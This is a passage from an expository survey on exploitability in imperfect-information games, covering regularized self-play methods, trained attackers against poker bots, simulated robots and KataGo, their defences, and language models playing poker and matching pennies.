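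*Regularized Nash dynamics* (R-NaD) keeps the pull strong and learns in rounds, moving the magnet to the latest policies at the end of each round. In the example above, with α fixed at 1, exploitability at the end of the first five rounds is 0.155, 0.102, 0.083, 0.062 and 0.050. Yu and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind, using MMD as the learning step, moves closer to equilibrium in every round and eventually converges, under some technical assumptions. Their proof requires exact information about the game. They give no such guarantee for their practical algorithm, NashPG, which trains a neural network on sampled games.

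R-NaD became well known through DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash reached the level of human experts through self-play alone, without search. The game has too many possible hidden arrangements for the search methods of the time.

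### Seven thousand training runs

By 2025 there were dozens of specialised methods, but researchers had measured the exploitability of most of them exactly only in games about the size of Leduc. Rudolph and colleagues argue that such games test the wrong skill, because a learner meets the same few information states repeatedly and has to get the probabilities there nearly perfect, while in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen.

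MMD's success also led researchers to doubt the usual view that ordinary policy gradients do poorly in these games. Like MMD, PPO raises expected winnings, encourages entropy and limits the size of each update. They hypothesized that PPO and similar methods, properly tuned, would do at least as well as deep methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

To test this, they wrote software that computes exact best responses in five much larger games. It stores policies in a form about a thousand times more compact than the full game tree and takes less than two minutes per policy. The games, which have between 6 and 27 million information states each, are Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player and the ordinary and abrupt versions of 3 × 3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

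They compared seven methods: NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER, R-NaD, PPO, MMD and PPG (phasic policy gradient), a relative of PPO that trains its policy and critic in separate phases. All used networks with three layers of 512 units and trained for 10 million steps per run. The experiment had two stages:

1. *Tuning.* For each method in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds, or 5,250 runs in all. They drew each setting at random from a range around its default, typically from an eighth of the default to eight times it.
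2. *Evaluation.* They took the five combinations with the lowest average exploitability and trained each again with ten fresh seeds, another 1,750 runs. Without this stage, a method could look good because one of its many tuning runs had been lucky.

PPO, PPG and MMD performed best and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO did badly except in ordinary Dark Hex, where some runs found an equilibrium. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

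PSRO may perform best in Dark Hex because the first player doesn't need to randomize to play an equilibrium strategy on a 3 × 3 board. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy with which the first player always wins on that board. The second player's policy doesn't affect exploitability, because the first player's best response wins every game against any policy.

Rudolph and colleagues plot most of their final exploitability results but list PSRO's in an appendix. An exploitability of 1 means that a best response wins every game from both seats.

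| Game | Information states | PSRO, best tenth of settings | PSRO, median setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.72 or lower | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.75 or lower | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.79 or lower | 0.99 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.80 or lower | 0.99 |

PSRO's poor results don't seem to come from its default of 1,000 training games per best response. Results got worse in tests over a range with 20 times as many games, presumably because training each policy for longer left time for fewer policies.

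The appendix gives approximate exploitabilities for MMD of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, from a check that the code reproduced earlier results. The exact values could be higher, because the trained opponents used to estimate them may have missed the best reply. Both estimates are far below PSRO's, but discounted CFR reached 0.0004 and 0.0010 in the same games. An opponent who gains an average of 0.20 per game wins 60% of games if there are no draws. The policy-gradient methods did best in this comparison but did not come close to an equilibrium.

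### Limits of the comparison

Rudolph and colleagues stress that they have not shown that their hypothesis is true. Four of the five games resemble each other. They tested the original NFSP and PSRO but none of the many later variants, any of which might do better. Good settings may lie outside the ranges they searched. All the methods seemed to keep improving after 10 million steps, so the ranking could change with longer training.

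The learners trained for only 10 million steps, too few to visit even half of Abrupt Dark Hex's 27 million information states. NFSP's default settings came from an example that trains for 20 million *games* of Leduc, which is tens of thousands of times smaller. By contrast, the policy-gradient methods started from an entropy coefficient of 0.05, which earlier work on MMD had found to suit such games. The comparison is therefore good evidence of what a developer can get from each method with moderate effort, but weaker evidence of what each can achieve at its best.

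The entropy coefficient also helps explain why PPO had looked so poor in earlier papers. Averaged over the games, coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues found that the defaults in seven popular libraries were all between 0 and 0.01. Anyone who ran PPO as a baseline with default settings was probably using at most a fifth of the regularization it needed.

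Researchers had other reasons not to look further. They expected PPO to fail in these games, so a bad result did not prompt them to check the settings. They also had little incentive to make a baseline look strong next to their own method. Many judged agents by matches, which do not always rank agents consistently, so they could not easily tell whether a change of settings had helped.

### Replies and later tests

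Yu and colleagues accept that R-NaD did worse than policy gradients, but they suspect that the cause was its less developed update method, neural replicator dynamics, and not its moving reference. NashPG keeps the moving reference but updates the policy with PPO. Its exploitability was comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods in Leduc, Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. This supports using policy gradients and suggests that R-NaD's main idea is sound.

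Two papers on company takeovers test the hypothesis in auctions. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) uses a three-round auction with about 6,655 states, small enough to compute exploitability exactly. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, lower than CFR within the budget shown. PPO was competitive, but its results varied with the random seed. A plain deep policy gradient levelled off near 0.37, and NFSP improved only from 1.83 to 1.16 in 300,000 games.

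The second paper, *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), illustrates how hard it is to make such comparisons fair. It tunes the learning rate of the policy-gradient methods because those methods are sensitive to it, but uses recommended settings for NFSP and Deep CFR. Both papers also score the policy-gradient methods on an average of their late policies. A program can calculate this average exactly in small games, but averaging removes some of the circling a developer would face when using the latest network.

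In fighting games, the effect of regularization is less clear. *FootsiesGym* (2026) compares PPO with and without a schedule for the entropy bonus, and the two did about equally well. But the opponents in this test either acted at random or did nothing, so even a highly exploitable policy could have scored well.

MMD does not remove exploitability in larger games either. *NashDreamer* tests MMD in 13-card Goofspiel and Battleship by training PPO opponents against it. MMD's approximate exploitability fell with training in both games but was still 0.68 in one and 0.83 in the other at the last checkpoint.

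The largest test of plain PPO used Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players capture territory on a map they can only partly see. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network only against its current self, with an entropy bonus and no pool of past opponents. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

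Straka and colleagues deployed a moving average of the network's weights, which consistently played better than the latest weights. Averaging works here because recent, similar versions of one network dominate the average, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would produce a network that plays badly. The moving average smooths out sudden changes, and it differs from the average in fictitious play, which is taken over all past policies.

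### Ataraxos

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) applied the same principles to Stratego in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, has one network for arranging its pieces and another for moving them, both trained by self-play. The setup network has an entropy bonus, and the move network has a penalty for straying from a policy that picks a random piece and then a random legal move for it. Training begins with strong regularization and large updates and gradually reduces both.

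Sokota and colleagues found that the program stayed weak if they reduced the regularization too slowly. If they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play lost its randomness. It then stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

A third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games. During a match, Ataraxos uses it to search before each move:

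1. It samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, it plays the game forward up to 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides, and estimates the value of the resulting positions.
3. It uses these values for one more MMD update, which affects only the current decision.
4. It draws its move at random from the updated policy.

This avoids listing every possible arrangement, of which Stratego has more than 10³³. However, it isn't sound search, because it imitates a single training update and so can improve the policy only by a limited amount, however long it runs. Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of each part in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to scoring about 64%:

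| How the program chooses moves | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent has played at random | 2,148 |
| Search without the pull towards the reference policy | 2,174 |
| Search without the pull towards the move network's own policy | 1,733 |

The margins of error of the three middle rows overlap, but the last row clearly shows that the program played far worse with search than without it when nothing limited how far the search could move from the network's policy. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the search finding moves that worked against the simulated opponent, a copy of the move network, but not against others.

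Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that its policy was fixed and would not adapt to him. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned $100 for each win. In Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, Ataraxos won four 50-game series against three of the top four players.

DeepNash had an easier test, winning 42 of 50 games on a website that most strong players had already left, against people who did not know they were facing a program. At a 2023 demonstration it won 19 games and lost 9, and Niemeijer was among the players who beat it. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost at least $3 million to train, compared with less than $8,000 for Ataraxos. The two programs never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer works.

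### Why 20 games do not measure exploitability

Any opponent's average winnings set a lower limit on what a best response could win. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 per game against Ataraxos, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Exploitability can never be negative, so this result doesn't narrow its possible range. The match is strong evidence that Ataraxos is the better player and some evidence that its weaknesses are hard for a human to find.

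Computing a best response requires knowing the probability of every setup and every move. Niemeijer saw only 20 setups, each drawn at random from an enormous number, and had to infer everything else from play. If he had found a promising trick in the tenth game, he would have had only ten games left to test it, and the game involves enough luck that one win means little. An automated opponent could play millions of games against the fixed policy.

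### Differences behind the word "standard"

A2C, PPO and related standard methods have no typical level of exploitability. In Leduc, the exploitability of two A2C agents from the same software library differed by a factor of thirty. In the takeover auction, one policy-gradient method reached an exploitability of 0.0007, while another stalled at 0.37.

The best-supported explanation for lower exploitability is the strength of the regularization relative to the step size. This ratio determines whether the policy spirals inward or outward in matching pennies, and it appears in MMD's convergence condition. The entropy coefficient also had a large effect on exploitability in Rudolph and colleagues' runs. The regularization schedule has the next-best support, since constant regularization leaves a bias and regularization that weakens too soon lets the policy collapse. The exact formula for limiting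 updates seems to matter less, given that PPO, PPG and MMD performed about equally. A pool of past opponents is evidently not essential either, although Straka and colleagues' evidence for this comes from matches, not from measured exploitability.

How developers choose their settings is just as important and much easier to overlook. Rudolph and colleagues chose theirs by exact exploitability, which can be computed only in games small enough to solve. To judge how exploitable a PPO agent is likely to be, one needs to know its entropy coefficient and learning rate, how both changed during training, and what its developers measured when they picked them.

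## Finding exploits in games too large to solve

Rudolph and colleagues computed exact best responses in games with up to 27 million information states. An exact best response requires two passes over the whole game, which is infeasible for no-limit Texas hold'em, with about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and Go, with about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers usually freeze the agent instead and train an attacker to beat it.

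### What a trained attacker can prove

A frozen agent acts as part of the attacker's environment. Suppose the game is in position s, the attacker plays a, and the agent plays b with probability π(b | s). If P(s′ | s, a, b) is the chance that the game then moves to s′, the attacker faces

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the agent's actions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, define the attacker's single-agent problem in this way.

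Freezing the agent under attack removes most of the difficulties of self-play. Because the agent doesn't adapt, the attacker has no reason to keep cycling between strategies, and it never needs to randomize its actions to play a best response. DQN and unregularized PPO can therefore train good attackers even in games where they do badly in self-play. Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers using PPO with an entropy coefficient of zero.

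No attacker can earn more on average against an agent than a best response does, so an attacker's average winnings over both seats are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, apart from sampling error. This holds no matter how the attacker found the weakness or how badly it would play against anyone else.

An attacker's failure to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists, because the attacker may have learned badly. In 2020, Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against successive versions of an AlphaZero chess program. An attacker learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but attackers failed against every version from 100,000 steps onwards. The researchers suspect that these attackers never won a game and so never got a reward to learn from.

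### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a simple attacker for no-limit hold'em that needs no training. *Local best response* tracks what the agent is likely to hold and looks one action ahead:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats all the private hands the agent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the agent, it multiplies the probability of every hand by the probability that the agent would take that action with that hand. It then rescales the results to sum to one.
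3. For each bet it considers, it calculates how often the agent would fold immediately. It also calculates its own chance of winning against the remaining hands if both players only checked or called from then on.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected value, or folds if no action is worth more than zero.

Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling, b the size of the bet or raise, f the chance that the agent folds, and w the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. The value of betting is

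f P + (1 − f) [ w (P + b) − (1 − w)(c + b) ]

Suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is no bet to call, and the attacker would win 40% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is worth 4 chips. If a bet of 10 makes the agent fold half its hands, and the attacker wins 30% of the time against the hands that call, the folds add 5 chips to the average value of betting and the calls subtract 0.5. Betting is therefore worth 4.5 chips, so the attacker bets.

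Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition and a large program they call "full cards". The table shows the attacker's winnings in mbb/h under different limits on its play. In the rows marked "late", the attacker could only check or call during the first two of the four betting rounds.

| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full cards |
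|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or go all in (late) | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes (late) | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

With its best settings, the attacker won more than 3,000 mbb/h from every competition program. The programs would have lost only 750 mbb/h by folding every hand.

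These programs came from counterfactual regret minimization, not from self-play reinforcement learning or tree search. Their developers had used it to solve a smaller version of hold'em, in which similar hands counted as identical and players had only a few bet sizes. Even a sound algorithm can produce a player that is exploitable in the full game if it solves only a smaller one. The few bet sizes almost always included the pot-sized and all-in bets, so the losses in the second row come mainly from grouping hands.

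The table also shows that the attacker falls short of a true best response, which could never do worse with more options. Against Slumbot, it won 763 mbb/h when it could bet in every round and 3,763 mbb/h when it had to wait before betting. The attacker is greedy, so it makes large bets before it has much information about the cards, or makes the agent fold while the pot is small.

The full-cards program shows that a failed attack can make an exploitable strategy look safe. The program distinguished every hand but planned for only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all in. Restricted to the same actions, local best response lost 536 mbb/h, although an exact best response would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403 mbb/h, because the program had to treat any other bet size as one it had planned for.

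### A learned best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker: that both players will check or call to the end. Timbers and colleagues replaced this rule with a neural network and a deeper search, so that the method can work in other games. Their attacker uses information-set Monte Carlo tree search with one important change. At each decision:

1. It applies Bayes' rule to the agent's policy to calculate the exact probability of every hidden state, given what the agent has done so far.
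2. It draws a hidden state from these probabilities and simulates play from there. The agent's moves come from the agent's own policy. For its own moves, the attacker uses a version of the UCT rule that also takes suggestions from the network.
3. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates its value. If the game has ended, the attacker uses the real result.
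4. After the last simulation, it chooses a move based on the visit counts. The network later trains on these counts and on the result of the game.

The same search was highly exploitable as a Leduc player, but the faults that made it exploitable don't arise when it is used as an attacker. Exact sampling accounts for what the agent's bets reveal about its cards. The simulated opponent can't adapt to the attacker's private card, because its policy is fixed. Ties between actions are also harmless, since each tied action is a best response.

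In small games, the attacker's results can be compared with the exact answer. This table comes from the 2020 experiments and gives NashConv, in chips for Leduc and points for Liar's Dice:

| Game and agent | Exact value | Found by the attacker | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, random play | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc, A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice, random play | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice, A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |

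In the 2022 version, the attacker recovered 98% of the exact value against random play in Leduc. It also recovered at least 95% against rough equilibrium strategies in most of the small versions of Goofspiel and Scotland Yard Timbers and colleagues tried. The method is very slow for games this small. Computing an exact best response in Leduc took 30 microseconds, while the 2020 attacker needed 150 seconds, five million times as long.

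Which attacker does better depends on the agent. In limit hold'em, a player who always calls has a NashConv of 2,330 mbb/h. Local best response, which assumes its opponent will always call, found 2,310 of this, and the learned attacker found 2,270. Against random play, which has a NashConv of 8,800, the learned attacker found 7,960 and local best response only 5,690, because a good reply requires planning several actions ahead.

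Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, the learned attacker won 1,259 mbb/h. Local best response won 522 and 763 when it could use its options in every round, but 4,020 when Lisý and Bowling made it wait to use them. The learned attacker is more general and takes far more computation, but if the reconstruction is faithful, it missed over two thirds of a weakness that local best response, a simple poker rule, had already exposed.

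A learned attacker can also show how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compared two Leduc policies with almost the same exploitability, about one chip per hand. One always folded, and the other came from seven iterations of CFR+. The attacker needed more training to exploit the CFR+ policy. However, the attacker needs a list of all possible hidden states with their exact probabilities, so it can't be used on games like Stratego.

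### Why match results mislead

A match measures an agent against one opponent, who may not be trying to exploit it. In Leduc, a near-equilibrium player won 0.72 chips per hand from the A2C agent, less than a third of what a best response would have won. In Liar's Dice, the same kind of player won about 0.66 points per game from an A2C agent, more than 80% of what a best response would have won. No fixed factor therefore converts match losses into exploitability, even when the opponent plays near equilibrium.

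Matches can also rank agents in the wrong order. Slumbot beat Act1 in the 2016 competition, where no match among the top three programs was won by more than 24 mbb/h. But local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1, and it beat both by over a hundred times that margin.

Timbers and colleagues found a similar reversal in Go with two AlphaZero programs that trained their value networks differently. The weaker program won only 23% of its games against the stronger one, but an attacker beat the weaker program about 20% of the time and the stronger one about 40%. A developer who chose between them by playing a match would have picked the one that was easier to exploit. Both comparisons rest on lower bounds on exploitability, though, so a better attacker could change the order.

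Testing against a fixed set of opponents can also reward brittle agents, which score well by exploiting those opponents' quirks but remain exploitable themselves, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns.

### Attacks on simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that control simulated robots in two-player contests, including sumo wrestling, a football penalty and a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Other researchers had trained these agents by self-play against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacking agent for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many.

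In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The attacker stopped the runner in 86% of games while lying on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner and showed it an opponent in a typical starting pose instead. This "blind" runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, although it lost 78% of games against the normal blocker, up from 47%. So seeing the attacker's body was causing the falls. Unfamiliarity alone wasn't enough, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

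The attack didn't work everywhere. In humanoid sumo, where falling over loses the game, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One opponent fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, fewer than normal opponents did. It also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, which have fewer joints to put in strange positions.

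Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's wins from 87% to around 10%. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against normal opponents. A runner retrained against both the attacker and a normal blocker kept most of that ability, but the normal blocker's wins still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the original attacker, but used a different method: they lay down and tripped the runner.

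### Attacks on KataGo

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses could have reflected generally poor play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) ruled out this explanation for Go by beating KataGo, which plays far better than any human.

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker much like AlphaZero, but it played every game against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They could run this network on any position but did not use its weights directly. To keep the attacker from always losing, they started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones whenever the attacker won often enough. Timbers and colleagues had also found that gradually strengthening the opponent produces a much better attacker.

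A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Training an attacker against this patched version produced a more serious exploit, the *cyclic attack*. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

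The cyclic attacker won every game when KataGo played without search. It won 97% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

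### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but a version with further training won 47% of games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against new attackers: KataGo's training on cyclic positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. The table's result for the December 2023 KataGo with 65,536 simulations comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

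| Defended program | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
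| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then uses the rule against repeating a position to prevent KataGo from recapturing.

In each round of the repeated defence, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final version beat all the earlier attackers, but it lost to new ones that used the same idea with differently shaped groups. A human who understands the cyclic attack finds these variations about equally easy to handle.

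One possible cause of the weakness was KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might fail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, from scratch on its own self-play games. It had the same weakness. They now consider self-play the likely cause, but they did not test a strong program trained in another way, so a more general failing of neural networks remains possible.

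The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when the defender searched more, and attacks on defended programs generally needed more computation per win. The attackers still had an advantage, because each needed only a fraction of the computation that had gone into the program it beat. Most of the computation in the repeated rounds of defence went into finding attacks, which took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

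### What Go and poker have in common

Both players in Go see the whole board, so a failure to randomize, strategy fusion and non-locality cannot explain KataGo's losses.

In both Go and poker, an attacker can steer the game into positions that self-play seldom reaches, so the agent has little experience with them. This fits KataGo's confidence in rings of stones that can no longer be saved, and its failures against new shapes after training on old ones.

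With enough simulations, a Go search eventually finds the right move even if the network's evaluation is wrong, and the cyclic attacker did win less often as KataGo searched more. In poker, however, extra simulations can reinforce a wrong answer in an information-set search. The Go attacks are therefore strong evidence against relying on self-play to find a program's weaknesses, but they don't show how much damage hidden information does to a poker program, which can also have weaknesses that self-play misses.

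The robot contests are closer to Go because the robots see each other's positions, though they move at the same time. The test with the blind runner suggests that the network responds badly to unfamiliar observations, not that it fails to randomize.

### Attacks since 2025

Recent work mostly repeats this pattern in new games. *Reinforcement Learning* trained PPO attackers against the highest-rated policy from each two-player method it compared. The attackers learned to win more than half their games against each policy, so none of the methods had reached an equilibrium.

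*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attackers that are third parties in the video game StarCraft II instead of direct opponents. Here too, retraining the victims failed to protect them against retrained attackers.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) estimates the exploitability of Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training DQN attackers against frozen copies of it. The attackers won about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. A player who won every round with a successful bid would average 2. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the remaining exploits may also have become harder to find, so some of the drop in winnings may reflect the attackers' limits.

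Two papers from 2026 try to make such estimates more reliable. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* checks whether its attacker can recover the known exploitability of test policies, which mix an equilibrium policy with random play in an auction small enough to solve. The smallest exploitability the attacker can detect is about 0.01, so a reading of zero in the larger auction means only that it found nothing above that level. The paper therefore describes its result as a lower bound on exploitability, not as proof of an equilibrium.

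*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three different attackers and reports the most successful one. Two use policy-gradient methods, and the third looks one step ahead with a learned value function. Using several attackers helps when they fail in different ways, but picking the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones. The most successful attacker should therefore play new games before anyone treats its score as a lower bound on exploitability.

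Some reported attacks do not measure exploitability. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) finds that Q-learning, DQN and neural fictitious self-play agents in Kuhn and Leduc poker are vulnerable to an adversary that removes some of their legal actions. The rules of poker don't let an opponent do that, so even an equilibrium player could lose heavily to such an attack.

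## Relying on these methods against real opponents

Exploitability becomes a practical danger when four conditions are all met. The opponent must gain from the program's losses. The program's policy must stay the same long enough to study, or the opponent must be able to query a copy. The opponent must be able to play or watch enough games to find a weakness. Finally, the gain from exploiting the weakness must outweigh the effort and expense of finding it.

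### How much play an opponent needs

Kuhn poker shows roughly how quickly an opponent can learn. One of Kuhn's optimal policies for the first player is to check every card, so the first player can observe the second player while still playing optimally. After a check, an equilibrium second player bluffs with a third of their jacks, while the information-set search described earlier never bluffs. If the second player also checks, both players reveal their cards. An equilibrium player would check eight jacks in a row only about 4% of the time, and it takes about 24 hands to be dealt eight jacks. After that, the first player can safely fold every queen to a bet.

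Deterministic policies are highly exploitable and opponents can detect their errors quickly, but smaller errors take longer to find. The over-bluffing first player from the first section bets with half their jacks. A second player who calls every bet with a queen will see a jack a third of the time, and needs to see one only a quarter of the time to break even. It takes about 130 such calls, or roughly 500 hands, for the difference to reach two standard errors.

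Larger games have far more situations to learn about. An opponent who can run a copy of the program has a large advantage over one who has to learn during real matches.

### Weak opponents, single encounters and secrecy

Developers can reasonably reply that few opponents look for weaknesses. In the 2016 poker competition, for example, neither Slumbot nor Act1 won much from the other, although local best response beat both heavily. If a program will only face a known set of opponents who don't adapt, its results against them are a better measure of how well it will do than its exploitability. But people can copy an attack that they could never have found themselves, as a human player did with the cyclic attack on KataGo.

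A single encounter protects a program only if the opponent has not met other copies of it. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six language models on a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. Each decision took place in a new conversation, and the prompt told the model that it would not meet the other participant again. In one version, with a base prize of $10, the payoffs were:

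| Model's choice | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Model $80, opponent $10 | Model $10, opponent $20 |
| Bottom | Model $10, opponent $20 | Model $20, opponent $10 |

At equilibrium, the model would choose Top half the time, because only the opponent's prizes determine that frequency. But with reasoning switched on, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies when the large prize was eight times the base prize. Human subjects in an earlier experiment did so 96% of the time.

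An opponent who expects this can play Right every time. At the $10 base prize, the opponent then earns at least $19.50 on average, compared with $15 at equilibrium, and the model earns at most $10.50 instead of $18.75. The game isn't zero-sum, so these losses are not exploitability as defined earlier, but they show that a decision the model faces only once can be familiar to its opponent. Foster points out that if the habit persists across deployments, experience against one agent could help an opponent against others.

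Keeping a program secret deprives attackers of some of their best tools, such as local best response, which needs the program's exact action probabilities. But attackers learned to beat simulated robots by playing against them, and secrecy can't hide a weakness that comes from a widely used training method. Cyclic attacks have beaten KataGo and at least one other self-trained Go program.

Frequent updates help only if they change the weak part of the policy. KataGo's training on cyclic positions stopped the original attacker but not a retrained one. If a self-play learner is circling an equilibrium, each update may replace one exploitable policy with another. Drawing a saved version at random before every game is then safer. The opponent faces the average policy, so this protection holds even if the opponent has every saved version.

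### Radar jamming and network defence

Rudolph and colleagues list radar jamming, network security, aerial combat and racing among the areas where researchers have applied learning methods for hidden-information games. Opponents in several of these areas have strong reasons to look for weaknesses in a learned strategy.

*Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2022) simulates a radar that keeps changing frequency to avoid a jammer. The radar sends four pulses, each with three parts, and chooses one of three frequencies for each part. For each pulse, the jammer can target one frequency, spread its noise over a wide band, or copy the first frequency it intercepts. Neither side sees the other's current choice. The radar tries to maximize the probability of detecting its target, and the jammer tries to minimize it.

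They trained both sides in self-play with DQN, NFSP and Deep CFR, then compared exploitability. Deep CFR converged fastest, and DQN did not always converge. They also trained each method against four opponents that followed fixed rules. The table shows the resulting probability of detection:

| Fixed opponent | Learner's aim | Deep CFR | DQN | NFSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar uses one frequency throughout each pulse | Low | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
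| Radar never repeats a frequency within a pulse | Low | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Jammer targets only two of the frequencies | High | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Jammer always copies the first frequency | High | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

DQN was the least reliable method in self-play but the most successful against two of the four fixed opponents. This fits the earlier argument that a method can be poor at finding an equilibrium but good at finding best responses. In the second row, the radar's rule would have seemed to keep detection near 0.9 if it had been tested only against Deep CFR and NFSP, but DQN brought detection down to 0.68. These results come from simulation, so they don't show how either side would perform with real equipment.

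Some network defence researchers include the attacker in training. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses a form of double oracle in which an actor-critic method trains the best responses, so the defender faces trained attackers throughout.

However, those attackers are part of the training, so they are not an independent test. If the actor-critic attacker misses a weakness, the defender may never learn to fix it. A new attacker should therefore be trained against the finished defence, preferably one of a different kind.

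### Language models in poker

Most of the recent evidence on language models consists of match results. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium, and adjusted the results for luck. As of March 2026, the best model they tested, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 160 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb/h, more than twice the 646 mbb/h that a player lost by always folding.

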